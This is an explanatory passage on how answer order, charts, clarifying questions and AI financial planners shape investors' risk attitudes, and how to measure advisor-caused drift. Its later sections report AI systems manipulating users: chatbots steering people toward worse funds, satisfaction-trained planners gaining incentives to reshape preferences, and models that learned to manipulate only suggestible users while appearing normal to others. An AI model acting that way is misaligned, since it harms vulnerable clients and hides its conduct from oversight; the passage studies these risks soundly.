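A firm can make a question more neutral by removing leading words, but it still has to list one answer first. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, tested how much the order of answers matters.

Researchers surveyed 3,146 members of an American association of individual investors, about 92% of whom had been investing for more than 20 years. One question asked how large a fall in a $100,000 portfolio they could tolerate over a year, with four answers ranging from 10% to 40%. A random half saw the answers in the opposite order. When the 40% fall came first, 39% of investors chose it, compared with 28% when it came last. So at least 11 in 100 would have answered differently if the order had been reversed.

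The order of the options had an even larger effect on a question about investment horizon. Half of the investors chose the longest horizon when it was listed first, compared with 35% when it was listed last. Order shifted the answers to nine of the ten questions about preferences, opinions and forecasts, but had no detectable effect on six of the seven factual questions, such as those about age and education. People seem to favor options near the top of a list when they aren't sure of their answer.

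The survey answers had no consequences, so Yan and colleagues repeated the test with real clients of a large Chinese robo-advisor. Its 11-question form gives each client a risk score from 18 to 89 and places them in one of five risk classes. Clients with even account numbers saw the most cautious answer to each question first, and those with odd numbers saw the boldest first.

| | Cautious answers first | Bold answers first |
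|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,542 | 3,599 |
| Average risk score | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| In the highest risk class | 1,697 (48%) | 2,035 (57%) |
| In the lowest risk class | 161 (4.5%) | 78 (2.2%) |
| Bought a managed strategy during the trial | 910 (26%) | 836 (23%) |

The average score differed by only 3.35 points, but the highest class starts at 69, and this small shift moved many clients across that threshold. When the firm stopped varying the order, new odd-numbered and even-numbered clients scored about the same.

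A client's risk class affected what they could easily buy. The firm told clients in the highest class that their risk profile was "Aggressive", which is also the name of its riskiest managed strategy. That strategy has a target of 47% in stocks, compared with 24% for the most cautious one. Clients in lower classes saw a warning if they chose the Aggressive strategy, and had to retake the form before buying the firm's riskiest products.

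Among clients who bought a managed strategy, those who had seen the bold answers first put RMB 3,280 more into the Aggressive strategy, or about 12% of the average purchase. But seeing the bold answers first made clients about 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any managed strategy. Yan and colleagues suspect that some clients gave up because they found the strategy the firm steered them toward too risky.

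The evidence on purchases is weaker than the evidence on risk classes. The RMB 3,280 estimate is about twice its standard error. It also compares only buyers, and the order changed who bought, so the buyers in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Yan and colleagues expect a larger effect in the US, where robo-advisors usually turn the score into a portfolio automatically, but a Chinese trial can't confirm that.

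### What a balanced questionnaire can fix

The trial is strong evidence that a questionnaire does more than record preferences. For a client near the boundary between two classes, the layout of the form can decide the class, which the firm's files will then record as the client's own choice. Yan and colleagues warn that a firm could exploit this. A firm that earns more from risky products could list the more risk-tolerant answers first without making any false statement.

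The researchers also argue that a person's risk aversion is not fully determinate, because the order used on the form changed clients' investments as well as their answers. The results also fit a more modest explanation, that clients have a rough attitude to risk and the order sways those torn between two neighboring answers. On either view, neither version of the form gives the true answer.

A firm could show each version to a random half of its clients. Averaged over all clients, the biases toward boldness and caution would largely cancel out. But each client would still see only one version, so two identical savers could be placed in different classes because they were randomly assigned different versions.

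Yan and colleagues suggest getting a better estimate of one person's risk tolerance by averaging the answers to two different risk questions, one that lists the boldest answer first and one that lists it last. This works if both orders distort the answer equally. On the American loss question, the average answer on a four-level scale was 2.75 with the smallest loss first and 3.02 with the largest first. The midpoint is 2.89, but it is also wrong if only one order misleads people.

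Balancing the order also leaves the rest of the form unchanged, including the cutoff scores and the choice of answers. All four answers to the loss question involve accepting a fall of at least 10%, so someone who wouldn't accept any loss can't answer truthfully in either order.

### Facts, charts and simulated experience

Advisors also choose how to describe an investment. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared four ways of describing a risky fund to people who then divided money between it and a risk-free fund. One group read numbers, another saw a graph of the possible returns, and a third sampled simulated returns one at a time, so they saw how often losses occurred. The fourth used a "risk tool" that combined these formats. *Experiences and descriptions of financial uncertainty* (Lejarraga,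 Woike and Hertwig, 2019) lets readers try all four versions.

People who used the combined tool put more into the risky fund on average. The tool may have informed them, or it may have pushed them. A later experiment supports the first explanation. In it, people who had only read a description of a risky asset needed several rounds of investing before they held about as much of it as people who had started with a simulation. People seem to have learned quickly from the simulation what the others learned from their investment results.

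But a simulation can only be as neutral as the returns the advisor puts into it. If stocks will beat the safe rate by 3% a year and the advisor simulates a 5% margin, the saver will experience returns that are too high. The advisor also chooses whether the saver sees a chart of one-year or 30-year returns, which can change the saver's answer.

An advisor could compromise by showing both charts. Benjamin and colleagues review two experiments that tested a similar approach, in which researchers described a risky choice by the number of lives saved, the number of lives lost, or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who took the risk was between the shares for each description alone. One researcher treated this middle figure as people's uninfluenced preference, while the other team said only that seeing both descriptions may help people decide. The second view is safer because two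 opposing influences don't necessarily cancel.

### Letting clients reconsider

An advisor can show clients where different descriptions led them to different choices, instead of searching for one neutral description. Benjamin and colleagues tested this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about their yearly spending in retirement. In one version, students chose between $100,000 a year for certain and a risky plan with an even chance of a good or a bad branch. The good branch offered $150,000 or a further gamble, and the bad branch offered $72,000 or a further gamble.

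The students saw the same plans in seven formats. For example, one format showed a plan as two coin flips in a row, while another listed the final amounts and the chance of each. Students chose differently in these two formats about 26% of the time.

Benjamin and colleagues then showed students both choices on one screen and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match could say which one they preferred. Students could also keep both choices or switch both. If a student preferred plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, the student could rank the three plans or decline to do so. For comparison, they also asked students to reconsider some pairs of choices that already agreed.

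Two to four weeks later, 237 students repeated the whole procedure. By the end, conflicts between formats had fallen from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and circular choices from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students revised 46% of the conflicting pairs but only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed.

One kind of conflict persisted, at a rate of 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some students chose differently between the later gambles depending on whether they had first turned down the certain income. The income they had given up may have become their reference point. But a simple model of this predicts that people will take more risk after giving up a sure thing, and students shifted toward more risk and toward less risk about equally often. An advisor who sees this pattern in a client shouldn't assume it is a mistake.

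Reconsidering made students much more consistent within a session, but that doesn't show that it uncovered a lasting attitude. Students averaged 1.1 sets of circular choices at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, but 0.8 at the start of the second. Final choices in the two sessions matched 72% of the time, only slightly more than the 68% for first choices. Each session took about an hour, and Benjamin and colleagues say the procedure is probably too long and complicated to use directly in financial advice.

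### Keeping the choice or keeping the rule

A person whose choices break a rule of rational choice could decide that the rule is wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mostly students, that option and paid them according to their decisions. Participants first decided whether to let various rules choose for them. Under one rule, someone who picks A over B and B over C gets A rather than C. Participants accepted such rules about 85% of the time. They accepted deliberately absurd opposites, such as getting C rather than A, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever they read.

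In an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, participants decided whether to accept certain rules for making choices, then chose between lotteries that often lead people to break those rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. When shown the conflicts between their rules and their choices, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict alone in 37%.

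An advisor can't assume that a client who sees a conflict between their choices will want to resolve it. Benjamin and colleagues note that in an earlier version of their study, participants who broke the independence axiom, the rule at issue in Allais's puzzle, revised their choices only 34% of the time. Philosophers still dispute that rule, so an advisor has little basis for insisting on it.

### Asking one clarifying question

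When a client's risk answer changes, an AI planner could use a much shorter procedure and ask a single follow-up question. Bakshi and colleagues tested this in the audit that found language models relying heavily on the risk answer. They gave seven models the profiles of 200 real households, each with a previous risk answer and a new one that was one level higher or lower. The advisor asked which statement described the client's current willingness to take risk, and whether any difference from the earlier answer was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. In one script the client had picked the wrong statement, and in another the client had changed their mind.

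The table shows how far the recommended share in stocks moved, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models:

| | No question | Warning that answers are noisy | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client picked the wrong statement | 33.5 | 17.8 | 1.9 |
| Client deliberately changed their mind | 33.2 | 17.5 | 36.8 |

If the saver ticked a box by mistake, about $20,000 of the $60,000 would move without the question, and about $1,100 with it. The question removed nearly all of the unwanted change and kept the full response to a deliberate one. The noise warning roughly halved the response to both mistakes and real changes.

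These are best-case results. The scripted clients gave clear replies, and none chose "uncertainty", which may be the most honest answer for many real people. Bakshi and colleagues supplied the question, so the test doesn't show that a planner would ask it unprompted. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, which suggests that the improvement came from the extra information, not the dialogue.

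The question wasn't perfectly neutral, either. When a client's answer hadn't changed, asking about it led Claude Sonnet 5.5 to recommend 2.8 percentage points less in stocks. A real client might also return to an old answer only because the advisor displayed it, which scripted clients can't do. The method also needs an earlier answer for comparison, and it can't catch a false belief behind both answers.

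### Does pointing out a conflict push people?

Showing people a conflict between their choices suggests that they should fix it. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this pressure as the main limitation of their method. Students read on screen that they had chosen one way in one question "but" another way in a second. The researchers would now write "and", because "but" hints at an error. They also labeled the same plan with the same letters in different formats, which may have made matching choices look correct.

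The 1.9% revision rate for pairs that already agreed shows that students rarely changed an answer just because someone asked about it. It doesn't show how many changed an answer to look consistent, because those pairs were already consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck reduced the pressure to look consistent by letting people drop the rule, but they didn't give participants a reason to reject it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) objects that their procedure and another, which confronts people with their choices more directly, both involve some "education" or "preaching".

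Hearing both sides can change how people see the rules of consistent choice. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants read arguments for and against the rule that Allais's puzzle tests. Participants rated the argument against the rule as more convincing, although most of them made choices that followed it. An advisor who gives only the case for consistency therefore leaves out an argument that many clients would find persuasive.

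Pressure to be consistent can also lead people to take more risk. When the Cornell students revised their choices, they moved toward the riskier option on average. In a statistical model of the choices, this shift comes from a fall of about 70% in the variance of random errors, with no detectable change in underlying risk aversion. If the model is right, the students were fairly comfortable with risk, and careless answers had made them look more cautious than they were. A procedure that favors neither caution nor risk could then still move most people in one direction. Benjamin and colleagues don't know whether older people would respond the same way.

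An advisor can also push clients by choosing which conflicts to raise. A planner that questions the saver's caution but never boldness will increase its clients' stock holdings, even if each question is fair. A reasonable safeguard is to decide in advance when to raise a conflict and apply the same conditions to caution and boldness. The advisor should also let the client keep both answers because, as Sugden argues, neither necessarily reveals a "true" preference.

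### A conversation with the cautious saver

Suppose the saver refused all risk in answer to two questions that listed their answer choices in opposite orders. The saver also wants at least $100,000, in today's money, at retirement. A planner might begin with an open question: "What do you think could happen to money in a fund that holds shares in 500 companies?" The saver replies that it could fall a lot in a bad year but probably wouldn't disappear. That is accurate, so the planner has no false belief to correct.

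"You've told me you don't want any financial risk," the planner continues, "and that you'd like at least $100,000 in 30 years. Your $60,000 would probably grow to about $81,000 by then if you kept it in cash. You can change either answer, both or neither."

The saver asks how they could reach $100,000. "You could stay in cash and save about $550 more each year," the planner says. "Or you could hold 39% in stocks without saving more, which I estimate would give you about a 78% chance of reaching $100,000. The account would probably lose value in about one year in three, and if stocks fell 40% tomorrow, you'd lose about $9,400. I can show you other mixes, too."

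The saver says a loss like that would keep them awake, and that they can manage the extra $550. The planner records the decision and the reason, and offers to go over it again if anything changes.

An advisor who wanted the saver to buy stocks could have left out the option of saving more without saying anything false. Even with that option included, the planner influenced the saver somewhat by choosing to raise the conflict, mentioning cash first and using 39% as its example. But it gave the saver a workable way to keep either answer, and the saver can see what the recommendation depends on.

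The planner would point out to the bold near-retiree the conflict between wanting substantial risk and needing to live on the savings within three years. The near-retiree might understand the conflict and still want to keep both answers, but a regulated advisor couldn't recommend 77% in stocks. Offering a free choice and then rejecting the answer would be misleading, so the planner should explain the limit first and ask the near-retiree to choose within it.

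## How an advisor can change a client's attitude to risk

A saver who talks to an AI planner every month for 30 years might become more or less willing to take risks because of those conversations. The planner would then base portfolios on an attitude it had helped to create.

Advisor-caused drift is the difference between a client's later attitude to risk and the one the client would have had without the advisor. Suppose the cautious saver rates their willingness to take risk at 2 out of 10 today and 5 in three years. If the saver would have reached 4 anyway, perhaps because stocks did well, the drift is one point, not three. Drift can also occur when the rating stays the same. If a nervous advisor kept the saver at 2 when they would otherwise have reached 4, the drift would be minus two points.

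Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define an AI system's influence in much the same way, by comparing how a person's preferences develop when the system acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. For a financial advisor, the comparison depends on what the client would have done without the advisor, such as leaving the money in a bank or taking tips from a reckless friend.

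### Riskier portfolios and bolder clients

An advisor can change a client's portfolio by changing their beliefs about stocks, without changing their attitude to risk. On the earlier figures, a client with a γ of 10 should hold about 15% in stocks, and would move to 39% if their γ fell to 4. They would also move to 39% with a γ of 10 if they came to expect stocks to beat the safe rate by 12.5% a year instead of 5%, or to believe that volatility was about 11% instead of 18%.

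| What changes | Example | Would it last if the client left the advisor? |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | The saver minds the same chance of a loss less than before | Probably |
| Belief | The saver expects higher returns from stocks | Until new information changes it |
| Trust | The saver feels calmer because this advisor is in charge | Probably not |
| Holdings | The saver accepts a default of 22% in stocks | Until someone changes the portfolio |
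| Questionnaire answer | The saver ticks a bolder box to get access to a fund | There is no reason to expect it |

Only a change in attitude counts as drift, but most studies of real investors measure their holdings. Lambrecht and colleagues summarize a 2020 study by Loos and co-authors in which investors took more risk, diversified better and chased trends less after adopting robo-advice. Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that employees who used a robo-advisor in a large French employee savings plan rebalanced more and earned higher returns.

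Neither result shows that anyone's attitude changed. People may sign up for robo-advice because they already want more stocks. Bianchi and Brière partly address this by comparing users with "robo-curious" employees, who showed interest in the service but didn't join. But the two groups could have wanted different amounts of risk. A robo-advisor also makes investing easier, so a client who buys stocks after joining may be acting on an attitude they already had, like the employees in the workplace study who wanted stocks but put off buying them.

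As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured people's attitude to financial risk before and after AI advice and compared them with people who received none. The closest is *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, with a small bonus that depended on simulated returns. Participants then saw one of two randomly assigned AI recommendations and could revise their choices. The aggressive recommendation put 60% in high-risk products, and the conservative one put 20%.

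About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Those who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with almost 14 percentage points more in high-risk products than those who saw the other one. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation made no clear difference.

Afterward, participants rated their general risk tolerance from 0 to 10. The average was 5.12 in the aggressive group and 5.10 in the conservative group, so the advice changed what people held without visibly changing how they described themselves. This is weak evidence against drift in risk tolerance, because participants saw a single recommendation in a 20-minute survey, and Choi and colleagues collected the ratings as background information, not to test for a change in attitude. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment could have missed a difference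 of about 0.4 points.

### Information and experience

Teaching is the clearest way for an advisor to change a client. As described earlier, people who use an accurate simulation of stock returns tend to invest more in stocks, but the simulation probably changes their beliefs more than their attitude to risk.

Owning stocks might change a client's attitude to risk more, because the client finds out what a loss feels like. Holding 22% in stocks through a good decade is a very different experience from starting with 22% just before a crash. Alsabah and colleagues cite a report that clients of the robo-advisor Betterment tend to choose riskier portfolios after strong markets.

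Much of that change might have happened without the advisor. In the Italian study of the 2008 crisis, clients who had lost no money became about as cautious as clients who had lost some. If people react to the market whether or not they own stocks, an advisor who puts them into stocks has little additional effect on their risk tolerance.

### Trust

"Money Doctors", a 2015 model by the economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, proposes that people hire money managers partly for reassurance. In the model, a client who trusts a manager sees the same investment as less risky and is willing to hold more of it. Lambrecht and colleagues cite a later experiment that supports this, in which clients asked a manager to take more risk when they trusted that manager more.

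Suppose trust makes a client with a risk aversion (γ) of 10 act as if it were 5, but only with money this advisor manages. The client's equity share rises from 15% to 31%. If the client leaves for an advisor they don't trust, the share falls back to 15%, because their underlying attitude to risk never changed.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of human reassurance at a large German savings bank. Customers first decided whether to invest in personal loans, then received advice and made a final decision. Some got advice from an AI alone, and others from a banker who had seen the AI's recommendation and had the final say on what to advise. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier loans.

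Customers responded just as strongly when the researchers described the advice as coming from a banker alone, so they weren't simply assuming that a banker and an AI together gave better advice. A follow-up experiment suggested that emotional trust explained the response. The banker may not always have made customers bolder, since following advice about a risky loan can mean avoiding the loan.

### Notifications, points and prizes

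An investing app can encourage risk-taking without giving any advice. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment for the FCA that tested several common app features with over 9,000 people. The trade publication Finextra reports that push notifications increased the number of trades by 11% and the proportion of trades in risky investments by 8%, while points with a prize draw increased them by 12% and 6%. The features had a larger effect on women, younger people and those who knew less about finance.

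The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian regulator, gave 2,430 people $10,000 in play money. Those who earned points for buying and selling stocks made 39% more trades.

These experiments are good evidence that an app's design can change behavior. They don't show whether people would still take more risk after the notifications stopped, as we would expect if their attitudes had changed. Evidence from real accounts is less clear about causes. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports FCA research that found significantly worse returns among customers of apps that rely heavily on such features, but this may be partly because more impulsive investors prefer those apps.

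### Persuasion by a chatbot

Chatbots can be very persuasive about financial products. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any given investment, one fund paid more whatever the market did. The table shows how many people chose the better one:

| Source of advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
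|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training, paid by commission | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisors in both directions, and telling people about the bank's interest made no clear difference. But which fund was better didn't depend on a person's attitude to risk, so the chatbot must have changed what people believed about the funds.

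*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) measured preferences more directly, by having participants rate their options before and after talking to an AI agent. Those who talked to a manipulative agent came to rate harmful options higher and the best options lower. Participants rated the manipulative agents about as sound and informative as the neutral one, which suggests that many didn't notice the manipulation.

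Repeated use of an AI can also change a preference. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a study in which people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the share who preferred to discuss them with a human fell from 83% to 72%. By the end, this group's odds of preferring an AI were about three times those of people assigned to non-personal topics. The preference was about whom to confide in, so the result might have little bearing on investment risk.

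Persuasive advice doesn't always change behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person before making it. Participants found the chatbots more convincing and trustworthy than the humans, but their donations were no different from those of people who received no advice.

A chatbot might also influence clients by agreeing with them. If the bold near-retiree says every month that they have always been a risk-taker, and the chatbot always praises their courage, they may never develop the doubts that a friend would have raised. The chatbot would then have kept their attitude from changing, which also counts as drift. This seems plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

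### Retaking the questionnaire

Some firms reserve their riskiest products for clients with high risk scores. In the Chinese trial of answer order, for example, clients in lower risk classes had to retake the form before buying such products. A client who wants one has a reason to give bolder answers, even if their attitude to risk hasn't changed.

In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) studied 4,645 savings contracts at a French robo-advisor that lets clients change the recommended profile. Clients chose a riskier profile than the algorithm recommended in 1,645 cases and a safer one in 448. Among those who rejected a recommendation of 70% in stocks, almost three-quarters chose 100%. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many clients arrived with a portfolio already in mind.

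In the same study, people frequently went through the sign-up process more than once. If the firm had not let clients change their profile, some would presumably have changed their answers to get the portfolio they wanted. The study can't show how many, because these clients could change their profile instead. A firm should therefore be slow to conclude that a client who gives bolder answers the second time has become more willing to take risks.

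### When an advisor learns from choices it has influenced

An advisor can also mistake its own influence for the client's preference. Alsabah and colleagues' algorithm learns γ from clients' choices and assumes that a client's true attitude to risk depends on the market, not on the advisor. Capponi and colleagues' model also allows attitudes to change over time, but not in response to advice. If recommendations influence choices, as they did in South Korea, these methods can misjudge the client's attitude.

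Suppose two savers would each put 15% of their money in stocks without advice. Their advisor always recommends 10 percentage points more than the client's last choice, perhaps because the firm earns more from stock funds. Each saver chooses a share 40% of the way from the one they prefer to the one recommended, and that 40% is close to the South Korean result. The steady saver still prefers 15% afterward, while the adaptable saver comes to prefer whatever they chose last.

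In the first round, the advisor recommends 25% to both, and both choose 15 + 0.4 × (25 − 15) = 19%. Their choices then diverge:

| Round | Recommended to the steady saver | Steady saver chooses | Recommended to the adaptable saver | Adaptable saver chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 19% | 25% | 19% |
| 2 | 29% | 20.6% | 29% | 23% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 21.2% | 33% | 27% |

The advisor, using Merton's formula, would now estimate the steady saver's γ at 7.3 and the adaptable saver's at 5.7, although both began at about 10. If the advice stopped, the steady saver would go back to 15% and the adaptable saver would stay at 27%, so only the adaptable saver has drifted. If it continued, the steady saver would level off just below 22%, but the adaptable saver would keep adding 4 percentage points each round.

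An advisor with no bias toward stocks can still permanently change how much a client invests in them. Suppose it recommends 39% in stocks once, then repeats whatever the client last chose. The steady saver chooses about 25%, then 19%, then 17%, and gradually returns to 15%. The adaptable saver chooses 25% and stays there.

The advisor could ask clients to choose a portfolio before showing them a recommendation. This would reveal that the steady saver still wants 15%. It wouldn't help with the adaptable saver, who by then would sincerely want 27%.

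### Rewarding an advisor for satisfied clients

Carroll and colleagues show that a system can have an incentive to change people's preferences even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a firm trains a planner to maximize the total of a client's monthly satisfaction scores. The client gives 7 out of 10 every month while holding cash. With stocks, the client would give 3 in the first month and 9 in every later month, after getting used to the risk. Over two months, cash would total 14 points and stocks 12. Over four months, cash would total 28 and stocks 30, so a planner that looks four months ahead gets a higher total by moving the client into stocks and changing their attitude to risk.

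A more general version has been proved for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives, but it can also make the system overlook the long-term harm of influence that raises the score immediately, such as clickbait.

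Judging the planner by a different standard doesn't fully solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards, which would work roughly like this for a financial advisor:

| Judge the advice by | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The client's attitude at each moment | Rewards making the client easier to satisfy |
| The client's attitude at the end | Permits almost any influence that leaves the client pleased |
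| The client's attitude at the start | Can hold back a client who has good reasons to change |
| The attitudes the client would have had without the advisor | Gives up on helping the client learn more than they would have alone |
| The client's attitude at each moment, with a ban on influencing it | May prevent the advisor from doing much at all |
| The client's current attitude, looking only one step ahead | Still permits influence that pays off at once |
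| One attitude that the developer considers correct | Someone has to decide which attitude is correct |
| Every attitude the client could come to have | May permit only doing nothing |

Under the last standard, the advisor may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by each of those attitudes. The advisor could move a client to an otherwise identical fund with lower fees, because nobody prefers higher fees. Moving the saver into 39% stocks would not be allowed, because it is worse than doing nothing when judged by the saver's current attitude.

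In 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this kind of influence in language models by training them on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users, even when only 2% of all users were easy to manipulate, and behaved normally with the others. An average satisfaction score would therefore be a poor check on whether a financial planner is manipulating its most suggestible clients.

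### Which changes are legitimate?

Some drift in a client's attitude to risk is desirable. A good advisor might leave a client calmer about an ordinary bad year, or warier of putting everything into one company. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of influence can't always separate good changes from bad ones. In one of their examples, a system turns someone into a conspiracy theorist, but the same equations could describe an influence most people would welcome.

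A client's approval doesn't settle whether an advisor was right to change their attitude to risk. A saver whom an advisor pressured into loving risk may be glad afterward, but might have objected beforehand even to a well-founded change. How the change happened seems a better guide than whether the client approves of it before or after.

A useful test of a method for changing a client's mind is whether it would work just as well for a false conclusion. The chatbot in the fund experiment fails this test because it could lead people to either fund, so the fact that it persuaded someone is no evidence that it was right. A prize draw also fails, since it encourages trading whether or not the trades are good. An honest chart of 30-year outcomes passes because it would discourage the saver if stocks had poor prospects.

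Frightening a client can be equally manipulative. An advisor who showed the near-retiree dramatic footage of a stock market panic could lower their risk tolerance, much as the horror film did for students in Guiso and colleagues' experiment. Showing them what a 40% fall would do to their monthly income might also frighten them, but they would be afraid of a loss they could really suffer.

A firm that profits from changing a client's attitude to risk can still be teaching the client something true. Its financial interest is a reason to demand better evidence, such as proof that it explains losses to bold clients as readily as growth to cautious ones. Disclosing that interest is probably not enough, since disclosure didn't reduce the influence of the bank's chatbot, and Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result for chatbots that promote sponsored products.

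The hardest cases are those in which the client's attitude changes without pressure or false information. Suppose the saver spends ten years with 22% in stocks and gradually stops minding the losses. If the saver agreed to try this after seeing the risks, the new attitude seems as much their own as the old one. If the advisor bought the stocks despite the saver's recorded refusal, the saver's later comfort doesn't justify the purchase. Even then, moving the saver back to cash without asking would override the attitude they have now.

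## How to detect changes that the advisor caused

Suppose an AI planner's clients rate their willingness to take risk at 4.0 out of 10 on average when they join and 4.6 two years later. The planner may have caused the increase, or it may have had other causes. Measuring the planner's effect requires estimating how the same clients would have answered two years later if they had never used it.

### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

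For a single client, noise alone could produce a change this small. In a large group, random errors mostly cancel out, but only if the group wasn't unusual to begin with. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time (regression to the mean), because part of the first answer came from luck or mood.

Suppose the average rating in the population is 5 and the retest correlation is ρ = 0.57, as in the Basel–Berlin study. People who first answer 2 will average 5 + 0.57 × (2 − 5) = 3.3 the next time, and people who first answer 9 will average 7.3. Even if an advisor had no effect, it would seem to have made cautious savers who first answered 2 bolder by 1.3 points if it attracted mostly such people, or to have made its users more cautious if it attracted mostly bold near-retirees. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns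 that people easily mistake such changes for a program's effect when there is no equivalent comparison group.

The timing of sign-ups can make this worse. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes patients who enroll when their symptoms peak and then return to their usual state. Investors may likewise look for an advisor just after a crash frightens them or a boom excites them.

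Other changes are real but have nothing to do with the advisor. Markets rise and fall, and clients get older, retire or become ill. The bold near-retiree might become more cautious at 65 with any advisor or none. Average risk tolerance can also appear to rise because clients who grow nervous close their accounts, even if none of the remaining clients has become bolder.

Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people choose whether to use an advisor. Suppose users average 6 and non-users average 4, both at the start and two years later. Neither average has changed, so comparing changes shows no drift. But an analyst who adjusts for the first answer would expect the 2-point gap to shrink to 0.57 × 2 = 1.14, and would attribute the remaining 0.86 to the advisor. *The Ancova model for comparing two groups*, a statistics tutorial, explains that the two methods generally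 test different hypotheses. Neither method can show what the users would have answered without the advisor.

### A baseline and a fixed questionnaire

A monitoring program should begin by recording each client's attitude to risk, preferably twice, a few weeks apart, before the advisor shows them any recommendation, chart or simulation. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests that trials of pain treatments assess patients repeatedly before treatment because some join during a flare-up.

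A firm that writes its own questionnaire can shift the results just by reordering the answer choices, so a university or another outside body should run the questionnaire and keep individual answers from the advisor. Access to products also shouldn't depend on the answers, since that would give clients a reason to exaggerate their risk tolerance.

The questions have to be worded the same way each time, because even a small difference can make the baseline hard to compare with later answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study of chatbot users, the first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, but the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot. The researchers therefore left the first answer out of one of their main analyses.

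Because a 0–10 rating partly reflects beliefs about stocks, the survey should also include a gamble with stated odds. It should ask separately what return the client expects from a broad stock fund and how likely they think a 20% fall is. Trust needs its own questions. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) separates emotional trust ("I feel content about relying on this advisor for my decisions") from trust in the advisor's competence. The survey could also ask how much risk the client would take if a different advisor managed the money. If the cautious saver would accept 30% in stocks with this advisor but still only 5% with any other, trust is a better explanation than a new attitude to risk.

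### Random assignment and repeated measurement

The next step is to assign the advice at random. One option is to start a random half of new clients at once and the rest some months later. Until the second group starts, it shows what would have happened to the first group without the advisor. The other option is to assign clients at random to different versions of the advisor, perhaps by account number, as the Chinese robo-advisor did when it tested the order of answers.

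Comparing two versions of an advisor measures only the difference between them, so if both make clients half a point bolder, the comparison will show no drift. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, for example, only the group without advice could show that the AI and human advisors were equally ineffective rather than equally influential.

Clients waiting for a delayed start can ask a chatbot about investing. If many do, the comparison will understate the drift, so the survey should cover what other advice both groups have used.

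Giving each client both versions in turn, as is done to test some medical treatments, does not work here. Drift is a lasting change, so the first version would still be influencing clients while they used the second.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows why measurements need to continue. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk every weekday for four weeks with one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. After the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. People's sadness at the end of their conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. A single survey after the first session would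 have overestimated the lasting effect of warmth on engagement and missed the growth in sadness.

The moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, so testing only the two extremes would also have been misleading. A financial firm that compares only a very cautious planner with a very bold one might miss a stronger effect from a version in between.

Surveying the client's risk tolerance every three or six months would be reasonable, as would surveying it after a break from the advisor. If the client's rating returns to its old level during the break, the advisor did influence it, but only temporarily.

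### Estimating the drift

With random assignment, a simple regression can estimate average drift:

**later ratingᵢ = a + b × baselineᵢ + c × assignedᵢ + errorᵢ**

The terms are:

- *later ratingᵢ* is client *i*'s answer at the follow-up.
- *a* is a constant, which absorbs changes that affect everyone, such as a market crash.
- *baselineᵢ* is the client's answer before any advice, and *b* measures how closely later answers follow it.
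- *assignedᵢ* is 1 if chance put the client in the group that started at once, and 0 if the client had to wait.
- *c* is the average drift, in points on the rating scale.
- *errorᵢ* covers everything else, including noise and events in the client's life.

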